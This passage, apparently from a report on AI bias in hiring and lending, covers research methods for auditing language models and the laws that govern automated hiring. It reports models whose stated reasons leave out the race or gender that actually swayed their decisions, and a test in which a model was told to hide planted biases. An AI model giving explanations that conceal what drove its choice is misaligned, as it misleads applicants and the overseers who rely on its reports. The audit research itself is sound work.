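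The search has five steps:

1. Software sorts the cases into ten clusters of similar ones and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 cases, but not the audited model's answers. It proposes attributes that might sway a biased person, with one edit to strengthen each attribute and one to weaken it.
3. GPT-4.1-mini uses the edits to write two versions of each case. GPT-5.2 checks a sample and discards an attribute if too many of its pairs also differ in other ways that matter.
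4. GPT-5-mini reads the audited model's answers to unedited cases and drops any attribute that the model already cites in more than 30% of them.
5. The audited model decides 200 pairs for each remaining attribute, then more at each further stage. GPT-5-mini drops an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the flips. Testing also ends early if the result is already clear or has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant.

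Early stopping saved about a third of the queries but, like the monthly monitoring of an agent, it needs a correction for repeated checks.

### Correcting for many tests

Testing many attributes also requires a correction for multiple comparisons, as does testing the many positions in the pymetrics data. For one model's hiring decisions, 82 attributes reached the testing stage.

Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each attribute then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/82, or about 0.0006, which limits the risk of any false alarm across the whole search to 5%. The divisor includes attributes that the search later drops, since they could also have produced a false alarm.

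For the repeated checks, the threshold at stage $s$ is

$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha'$ is the corrected threshold of 0.0006, $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is the matching cut-off on the normal curve (about 3.4), $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and $t_s$ is the share of the cases used so far. Halfway through, a result must be so extreme to meet the threshold that it would occur by chance about once in 800,000 tests. The threshold rises to 0.0006 when all the cases are in.

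A more lenient alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The auditor sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th of $m$ with $0.05k/m$. With 82 tests, the threshold is about 0.0006 for the smallest $p$-value and 0.006 for the tenth. The auditor finds the largest $k$ that passes and flags the first $k$ results. This detects more real biases than Bonferroni and suits an audit meant to produce leads. Bonferroni is safer if each flagged result may lead to an accusation.

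### What the search found

The researchers audited seven models from 2025 on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. They found 52 unstated biases, whose effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The table shows six of them.

| Attribute the model favoured | Model and task | Effect, in points | Cited in flipped pairs |
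|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

In one pair of applications behind the first row, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model called the figure "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but praised his "strong income level" when it described him as African American.

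Excluding xAI's Grok, all 22 findings about gender favoured women and all 21 about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Some of these 43 findings overlap, because o3 proposed several versions of the same attribute. Claude's preference for women in hiring, for example, counts four times.

The new discoveries were Spanish fluency and the quality and formality of the English. The job description did not include Spanish, so the researchers checked whether models favour any second language. In a follow-up with four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. The researchers think this suggests ethnicity plays a part. The evidence is weak because each comparison had only 200 pairs, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The follow-up also left out QwQ-32B, the model with the original bias.

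Most of the other candidate attributes were excluded because the models cited them in their stated reasoning. In hiring, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and the models always cited it. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the models cited it 79% of the time. Stated reasoning therefore reveals many influences, including some of the largest, but it is a poor basis for concluding that an influence is absent.

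Grok 4.1 Fast cited demographic factors much more often than the other models. In the admissions task, it wrote that an applicant's probable minority status "adds diversity value". The search found no unstated bias in that task, but the model's decisions may still not have been even-handed, because the search discards openly cited attributes, often before measuring their effect.

### How far to trust the second condition

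A model that mentioned religion exactly when it mattered could still fall under the 30% limit, because many flips are random and religion made no difference to them. The published effect and $p$-value imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, with about 92 more in one direction than in the other. If random flips go equally often both ways, religion can be shown to have tipped those 92, or 26% of the flips, which is below the limit. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the flips, so it seems to have left it out in at least half of the cases where it mattered.

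The ethnicity result is much stronger evidence of omission. By the same calculation, about 150 pairs flipped and ethnicity caused at least 60% of those flips, yet Claude cited it in only 1.7%.

The search also depends on the quality of the variants. GPT-5.2 rejected 235 of 556 attributes, or 42%, because their pairs differed in too many ways. For example, the generator varied a school's prestige by replacing a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. It varied age by adding or removing decades of experience, and none of the sampled pairs passed. The hiring search therefore could not test that version of age bias. Bone and colleagues also struggled to separate age from experience.

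A person rated 75 pairs on a five-point scale, and 80% of those ratings were within one point of GPT-5.2's. This is a generous measure of agreement, because a one-point difference can change whether a pair passes.

GPT-5-mini, which judged whether a model had cited an attribute, agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 answers. Its mistakes were mostly reports of a citation where the annotators saw none, which would make the search miss unstated biases rather than report false ones. The researchers also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to admit. But the model was also told to always approve one group and reject the other, so the test shows little about whether the search can find a bias of three points. All the helper models came from OpenAI, and the search tests only attributes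 that o3 proposes.

A model trained to reason did not give fuller explanations either. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share the same base model, but only QwQ has had extensive reasoning training. On the loan task, each had three unstated biases. The models cited, and the search therefore dropped, almost the same share of significant effects (97.0% and 97.2%).

### When anti-bias instructions stop working

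An employer who finds a bias may try telling the model to avoid it, which worked well in tests by Tamkin and colleagues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether such instructions still work when a prompt contains the details a real employer would include.

Some of their tests used short invented scenarios, and others used real CVs of IT workers with only the name and pronouns changed. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade both penalising and favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

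With a simple prompt, four open models showed gaps of less than two percentage points. When the prompt also included the name of a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

Asking these commercial models for brief reasoning removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages on diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

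The explanations revealed none of this. *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, reports that more than 1,000 responses contained no sign of racial or gender bias. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 CVs for which changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model never cited race or gender. It accepted one CV with 20 years of mostly military IT experience under the name Tamika Williams, calling the skills transferable, but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, citing the mostly military experience as one reason.

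It is unclear why the extra details matter. One commenter on the post suggested that a model imitates how it expects the named company to hire, but that would not explain the effect of the "top 10%" instruction. Part of the reason may be that the simple test hid a bias that was already there. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in that test, so few candidates were close enough to the borderline for a name to matter. With the added details, Mistral accepted only 40%.

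As another commenter pointed out, the realistic prompts were still unrealistic because they described the company at length but the job hardly at all. A fuller list of requirements might leave less room for bias. Still, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that neither asking for reasoning nor adding a statement in favour of diversity reliably reduced gender bias.

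### Removing a direction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can test whether the activations contain information about a property, such as the applicant's sex, by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the numbers. They can also treat each list as a point in space and look for a direction that separates two groups.

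Karvonen and Marks found such a direction for race and another for gender in each layer, using the synthetic scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. For race, they averaged the activations for texts about white people, $\mathbf{r}_+$, and for texts about Black people, $\mathbf{r}_-$. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction $\mathbf{u}$. The product $\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle$ measures how far a set of activations $\mathbf{v}$ lies along it. The neutral point is halfway between the two averages:

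$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle \mathbf{r}_+, \mathbf{u} \rangle + \langle \mathbf{r}_-, \mathbf{u} \rangle\big)$$

While the model reads an application, the edit replaces the activations $\mathbf{v}$ with

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \big(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle - b\big)\,\mathbf{u}$$

If white-associated texts average 6 along the direction and Black-associated texts average 2, the edit moves every text to 4. It does not change the activations in any perpendicular direction. The edit applies to every piece of text in every layer, and a matching edit does the same along the gender direction. Moving everything to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

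With this edit, the gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every case and below 1 point in most, even though the directions came from invented scenarios rather than CVs. The next table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns give the share of candidates accepted before and after the edit.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, in points | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt |
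|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting bias. That can explain only part of the change for Gemma 3 12B, because closing gaps of 12 points or less would not raise the overall rate by 13.5 points. The edit also made this model more lenient, so an employer would have to reset its threshold.

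They tested the edit only on open models, because it requires access to the activations. They also did not compare it with further training on the same data, which might work equally well. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan only halved racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

### Whether the edit also removes proxies

A proxy, such as a candidate's college, can reveal race even after an employer has masked the name. Karvonen and Marks removed names and e-mail addresses from the CVs and added membership of a college alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Because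 the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, the reduction is the best evidence that the models were responding to race.

The edit can therefore neutralise a proxy that influences the model by suggesting which group a person belongs to, but not one that the model penalises directly. An agent that treats a career break as a sign of weak commitment will still reject more women, even if its activations don't distinguish them from men. In the payroll search, a database filter applies the 20-mile limit, so editing the model's activations doesn't change it.

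Some information about the group may also remain in a form that a single direction does not capture. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) checks for remaining information by measuring how well newly trained classifiers can recover the group from the activations after the removal. The same check would suit an audit. The paper also measures how much useful information the removal destroyed, since removing information about the group conflicts with preserving useful information.

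### Equal decisions and unequal activations

Internal access can also reveal differences that have no visible effect on decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black-associated and white-associated names. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with white-associated names. Its decision differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. Judged by its decisions alone, the model showed almost no racial bias.

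The average difference between the model's activations for the two versions grew from layer to layer and almost vanished in the last one. The researchers then added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with white names, moving them towards the Black average. At the strongest setting, 40 times the natural difference, adding it in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. Moving the activations in either direction never turned many rejections into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, the method worked best on approved applications with Black names.

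Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses a racial signal that could still affect its decisions. Pushing the signal to 40 times its natural size did change decisions, but no real application contains a signal that strong, and a push that large might disrupt the model. As a control, they used the same multiplier to push applications along the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, and few decisions changed. However, that difference was much smaller, so the push was weaker.

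A more practical test checked whether ordinary instructions could bring out the bias. Another model searched for prompts that lowered approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The most effective prompt produced approval rates of 37.6% for white names and 10.0% for Black names, but it told the model to judge the applicant's "social credibility", including by name. The two prompts that never referred to names produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points. An employer is unlikely to accidentally tell a model to judge applicants by name, but might well ask for applicants who fit an "established mold".

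Like the signals of expertise in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, an internal difference is a reason to test more contexts, but it is not in itself evidence that anyone received a worse decision.

### From activations to training data

Internal access can also help explain where a bias came from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

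The researchers compared ten pairs of models, with and without post-training, to isolate its effect. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. This supports Gao and colleagues' suspicion that post-training overcorrects.

Wang and colleagues then looked inside Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data are public. In the last layer of the 32-billion-parameter version, post-training had shifted the contributions of race and gender in favour of Black and female candidates, and the contribution of disability slightly against disabled candidates. Among the safety examples in the training data, those advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. This fits the model's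 behaviour well but doesn't prove that the shortage of examples caused it. Testing that would require adding more of them and retraining the model.

### Who can look inside

The kind of audit a person can carry out depends on what they can see. The names in the first column come from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026).

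| Access | Who typically has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Outside researchers and regulators | Matched tests and the search for unstated biases |
| Grey-box: also logs, instructions and tool calls | An employer that uses a supplier's model | Outcome audits and replays of a single step |
| White-box: also weights and activations | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Finding, pushing and removing directions |
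| Outside-the-box: code, training data and internal test results | The developer | Tracing a bias to its training |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of outside evaluations, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that competition is making companies more secretive. Karvonen and Marks, Tripathy and Buckmann, and Wang and colleagues could examine activations only in models with public weights.

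Newer closed models can only be tested from the outside. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 CVs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, varying signals of gender, ethnicity and origin. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, neither model showed a significant group effect on scores or ranks. But both models were so inconsistent that the test could easily have missed a small effect. When they scored identical CVs again, about 30% of Luna's top-five candidates changed, as did 18% of Sol's. Jev, the commercial decision-making model, gave nearly the same scores every time, and the same test detected significant group differences of up to 0.37 points out of 100.

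An auditor with access to a model's internals can avoid much of this noise. Tripathy and Buckmann measured how strongly the model preferred approval to rejection in each case, rather than recording only a yes or no, so they could have detected a shift too small to change any decision. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also argues that changing a name alters only one of the many clues to a concept such as gender, whereas changing the model's internal activations can shift the concept itself. It is also harder for a model to pass such a test just by recognising it.

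An employer that rents a closed model can still run the search by Arcuschin and colleagues on its own cases, with its own instructions, but only the supplier can edit the model's activations. To have the option of editing the payroll agent's activations, the employer has to run a model with public weights or get the supplier to make and test the edit. It would then have to repeat the test after each update, because the direction for race may differ between versions.

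## When the law treats an agent's output as a decision

An employer whose agent reads 300 applications and selects six can call the result advice, because a recruiter still chooses whom to hire. Whether the law treats that result as a decision matters most to the other 294 applicants, since rights to a notice, an explanation or a human review usually apply only when a decision has been made. Whether anyone must check the agent for bias is a separate legal question, and a law can be strict on either question while leaving the other open.

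### Drawing strongly on a score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

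An employer might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign off on whatever the software produces. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led to refusal almost every time. The EU judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

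By the same reasoning, the agent's shortlist is very probably a decision about the 294 people left off it, even though a person chooses among the six on it. This extends a ruling about credit, and the court did not define how much reliance counts as strong. A recruiter who follows severely biased advice as closely as the US participants did would probably be relying on it strongly, but one who overrules the AI as often as the European professionals did might not be.

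### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services.

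The act applies if an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if the software doesn't decide alone. The output must both be more than a minor ("non-de minimis") factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or constraining the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count, and neither does a tool used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An agent that picks six people out of 300 does more than summarise or organise information.

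A company that uses a covered system must give notice beforehand. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must explain the decision and the part the software played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the case, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. These conditions are sensible, but each review covers only one file, so it is unlikely to reveal a difference in rates between groups.

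The attorney general may write rules to clarify the test. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two versions. Under Standard 1, a factor is minor only if its effect is trifling, while under Standard 2, it can be minor if independent information played a significantly larger role. Both versions presume material influence if the output concerns the person, the outcome is consistent with the output, and either the decision-maker reviewed the output or it screened what the decision-maker saw. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, expected the choice of standard to determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fall under the act.

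The interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but objected to the third part of the presumption. That part presumes that the tool influenced a trained reviewer even if she independently reached the same conclusion, which the Chamber says confuses correlation with causation.

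The objection has some force, since a good tool and a good reviewer will often agree. But a reviewer's agreement after seeing the output can't show independence either. The best evidence is a judgement the reviewer recorded before seeing the output. Standard 1 explicitly listed such a record, while Standard 2, as proposed in August, listed independent review, authority and expertise instead. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also accepts other evidence recorded at the time, so an employer could still use a record of the reviewer's earlier judgement.

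The October draft also accepts a consistently applied hard cut-off as grounds for rebuttal, and the Chamber wants to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria altogether. When an employer uses an agent, it matters who set the cut-off. In the payroll search, the agent itself chose the rule of five unbroken years. If the employer could rely on that rule as a fixed criterion, a choice that disadvantages women would help take the system outside the act.

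### One shortlist under four laws

California's new privacy regulations also apply from 1 January 2027, but their test is narrower. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Small businesses are mostly exempt, whereas Colorado's act has no size limit.

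New York City has used another test since July 2023. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The table applies the four tests to the 294 people whom the agent left out.

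| Law | If nobody reads their files | If a recruiter reads every file and sees the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Very probably an automated decision | Depends on how strongly she relies on the agent |
| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered where she agrees with the agent, unless the employer shows independent review |
| California | Covered, if the business is large enough | Not covered if she understands the output, weighs other information and can overrule it |
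| New York City | Covered | Covered only if the output outweighs every other criterion or overrules her |

All four laws therefore cover a rejection that no person reviewed. They differ when an employer adds a human reviewer. In California, a competent reviewer exempts the system from the rules, even if she follows biased advice as closely as people did in the experiments. Colorado's presumption fits that evidence better, but it requires someone to examine how the reviewer worked.

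The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included a similar case, in which an employer uses a tool to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview and sends notices to the other 77. The draft also required the stated reasons to be accurate, and said that an employer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the system influenced the outcome. Employers that use language models could find this standard hard to meet, because the models' written reasons sometimes omit the factor that decided the outcome. An employer that copied an agent's explanation into a letter might unknowingly give the applicant a false explanation.

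These tests give much less protection to people the agent's search never found. Colorado excludes "search" from its definition of a consequential decision, alongside advertising and content moderation. The exclusion may be meant for search engines, but an employer could argue that it also covers an agent searching for candidates. New York City's guidance exempts tools that scan a CV database or contact potential candidates, because those people have not applied for a specific job. Even if a law gave rights to people the search missed, nobody would know whom to notify.

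### Whether Colorado can enforce its act

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days before enforcement to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

A lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the rulemaking ended. A court order of 27 April paused enforcement. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) adds that xAI must ask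 for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules. The attorney general must adopt those rules by 1 January 2027, so the act may face a new challenge within weeks of taking effect.

At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time. The Department of Law had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding. Consumer groups also objected, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

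None of these duties requires an employer to measure whether its agent favours one group. Developers must disclose "known limitations" and "known risks", but a developer that has never tested for bias may know of none. In August the Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests, or say that they had done none. People can still sue for discrimination under existing state law, and the act allows such claims against both the company that uses the software and the one that developed it. It divides liability between them according to fault, and voids most contracts that would shift one's liability to the other.

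### New York City's annual audit

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

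Combining sex and race is valuable because an advantage for Black women can mask a penalty for Black men, as it did with GPT-3.5. However, no ratio counts as failing the audit. The employer whose agent invites 20% of men and 15% of women could publish the ratio of 0.75 and keep using the agent, unless another law prohibited that. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, although researchers have found models biased on both.

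The audit also shares the weaknesses of other outcome audits. It examines one tool and not the whole hiring process, can combine data from many jobs and employers, and goes out of date when the supplier updates the model. The city doesn't let auditors estimate missing race or sex data from names or addresses, which avoids estimation errors but leaves out everyone who did not provide that data.

Few employers seem to publish audits or notices. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find audit results from only five companies. Researchers at Cornell and elsewhere later checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that decides its tool falls outside the law's definition has nothing to publish. Outsiders usually can't tell an exempt employer from one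 that is ignoring the law.

The city's enforcement hasn't resolved this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and found inaccurate compliance reviews. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one violation. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

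The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the period. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations.

### Duties to test in Europe and other states

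The EU's AI Act regulates the system rather than each rejection. It classifies AI intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including systems that target job adverts or filter applications. The company that provides such a system must examine the training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce them, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs.

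A shortlisting agent is unlikely to be exempt from these duties on the grounds that it only gives advice. The act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, but never those that profile people. An employer that configures a general-purpose agent to screen applicants may have changed the agent's intended purpose, which can make the employer the provider in law, with the provider's duties.

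These duties are not yet in force for hiring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

California encourages employers to test their systems for bias but does not generally require it. Under state civil rights regulations in force since October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. The state's new privacy regulations add another incentive. They normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer using this exception needs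 some evidence that its tool meets those conditions.

Two other states have extended ordinary discrimination law to AI. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, that require notice and forbid the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. They apply to AI that has a discriminatory effect and forbid using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The payroll agent's 20-mile limit could raise a similar question, although it isn't a postcode filter.

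Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, signed in June 2026, is more modest. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that since 1 October an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated system. More detailed duties to tell people about such tools take effect in October 2027. Neither state requires regular audits, as New York City does, so employers must decide how much testing the risk of a lawsuit justifies.

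### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit of this kind is against a supplier, Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's recommendation system discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the May 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

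US employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, but it also covers their agents, in the legal sense of those who act on their behalf. Workday was not going to employ the applicants, but in July 2024 the court allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their traditional role to Workday by having it reject some applicants and recommend others. A spreadsheet's supplier would not be an agent in this sense, because a spreadsheet takes no part in the choice. On this theory, the more judgement an AI recruiting agent exercises, the harder it is for its supplier to claim that it only sells a tool.

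In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action. The order allowed Mobley to notify people who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 at age 40 or older, and they had until 7 March 2026 to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the collective may include millions of people. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. The action includes only those who choose to join, so these figures indicate its potential size.

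In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the age claim should fail because federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts covering other parts of the country have taken that view. The California court had rejected it in 2017, and it again allowed the claim to continue. A higher court could still disagree, and rejected older applicants would then have to prove intent, which is much harder.

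The court could also decertify the collective. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the first stage of certification is lenient. Once the parties have exchanged evidence, a defendant typically moves to decertify, and the court then examines more closely whether the members are in a similar position. Workday's customers set their own requirements, so the company can argue that there is no single practice to judge. The plaintiffs answer that the same recommendation system screened them all.

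As with pymetrics, a combined figure for Workday could hide disparities in individual jobs, which would complicate the plaintiffs' case, or show a disparity that doesn't exist at any single employer, which would complicate Workday's defense. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

The plaintiffs in a newer case, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, do not need to prove bias. The two job applicants argue that the reports Eightfold's hiring software produces about candidates are consumer reports, like those of a credit agency. If they are, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would give applicants the right to see and dispute them. A victory could give applicants access to information that suppliers now keep to themselves, though it would not show that the scores are unfair.

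### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC at first backed Mobley's effort to keep his case going, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department went further, accepting a statistical disparity only as a sign of probable intentional discrimination.

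Supporters of this change argue that disparate-impact liability works against equal treatment. An employer that fears a lawsuit over its selection rates has a reason to adjust them by choosing people according to race or sex, which Title VII forbids. A gap can also come from differences in qualifications that the employer isn't responsible for, and defending a legitimate requirement in court is expensive. On this view, the law should focus on how an employer treats individuals, and unequal selection rates alone don't prove discrimination.

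Defenders of the doctrine reply that unequal totals alone have never been enough for liability, since an employer can defend a requirement that the job needs. An employer can also comply without considering anybody's group, by dropping a requirement that serves no purpose. If the payroll agent's requirement of five unbroken years doesn't predict better work, removing it also helps men with career breaks.

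The concern about pressure is more convincing when selecting by group is the only quick way to correct a ratio, as with an agent told to keep its shortlists above 0.8, than when an audit can identify an unnecessary filter. A test that depends on intent also suits software poorly, because an agent may reject people with career breaks without anyone at the company meaning to exclude women or even knowing about the rule.

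The federal change doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and state laws such as Illinois's still apply to discriminatory effects. But the administration has begun to challenge the states. Its intervention against Colorado was its first attempt to strike down a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal from July that singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

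Employers still have a legal reason to test their agents, because disparate treatment remains unlawful whichever group it harms, including men, whom many recent models disfavour. If a man could show that an agent rejected his application but accepted the same one under a woman's name, he would have evidence of unequal treatment that doesn't rely on disparate impact, though he might still have to link it to someone's intent to discriminate.
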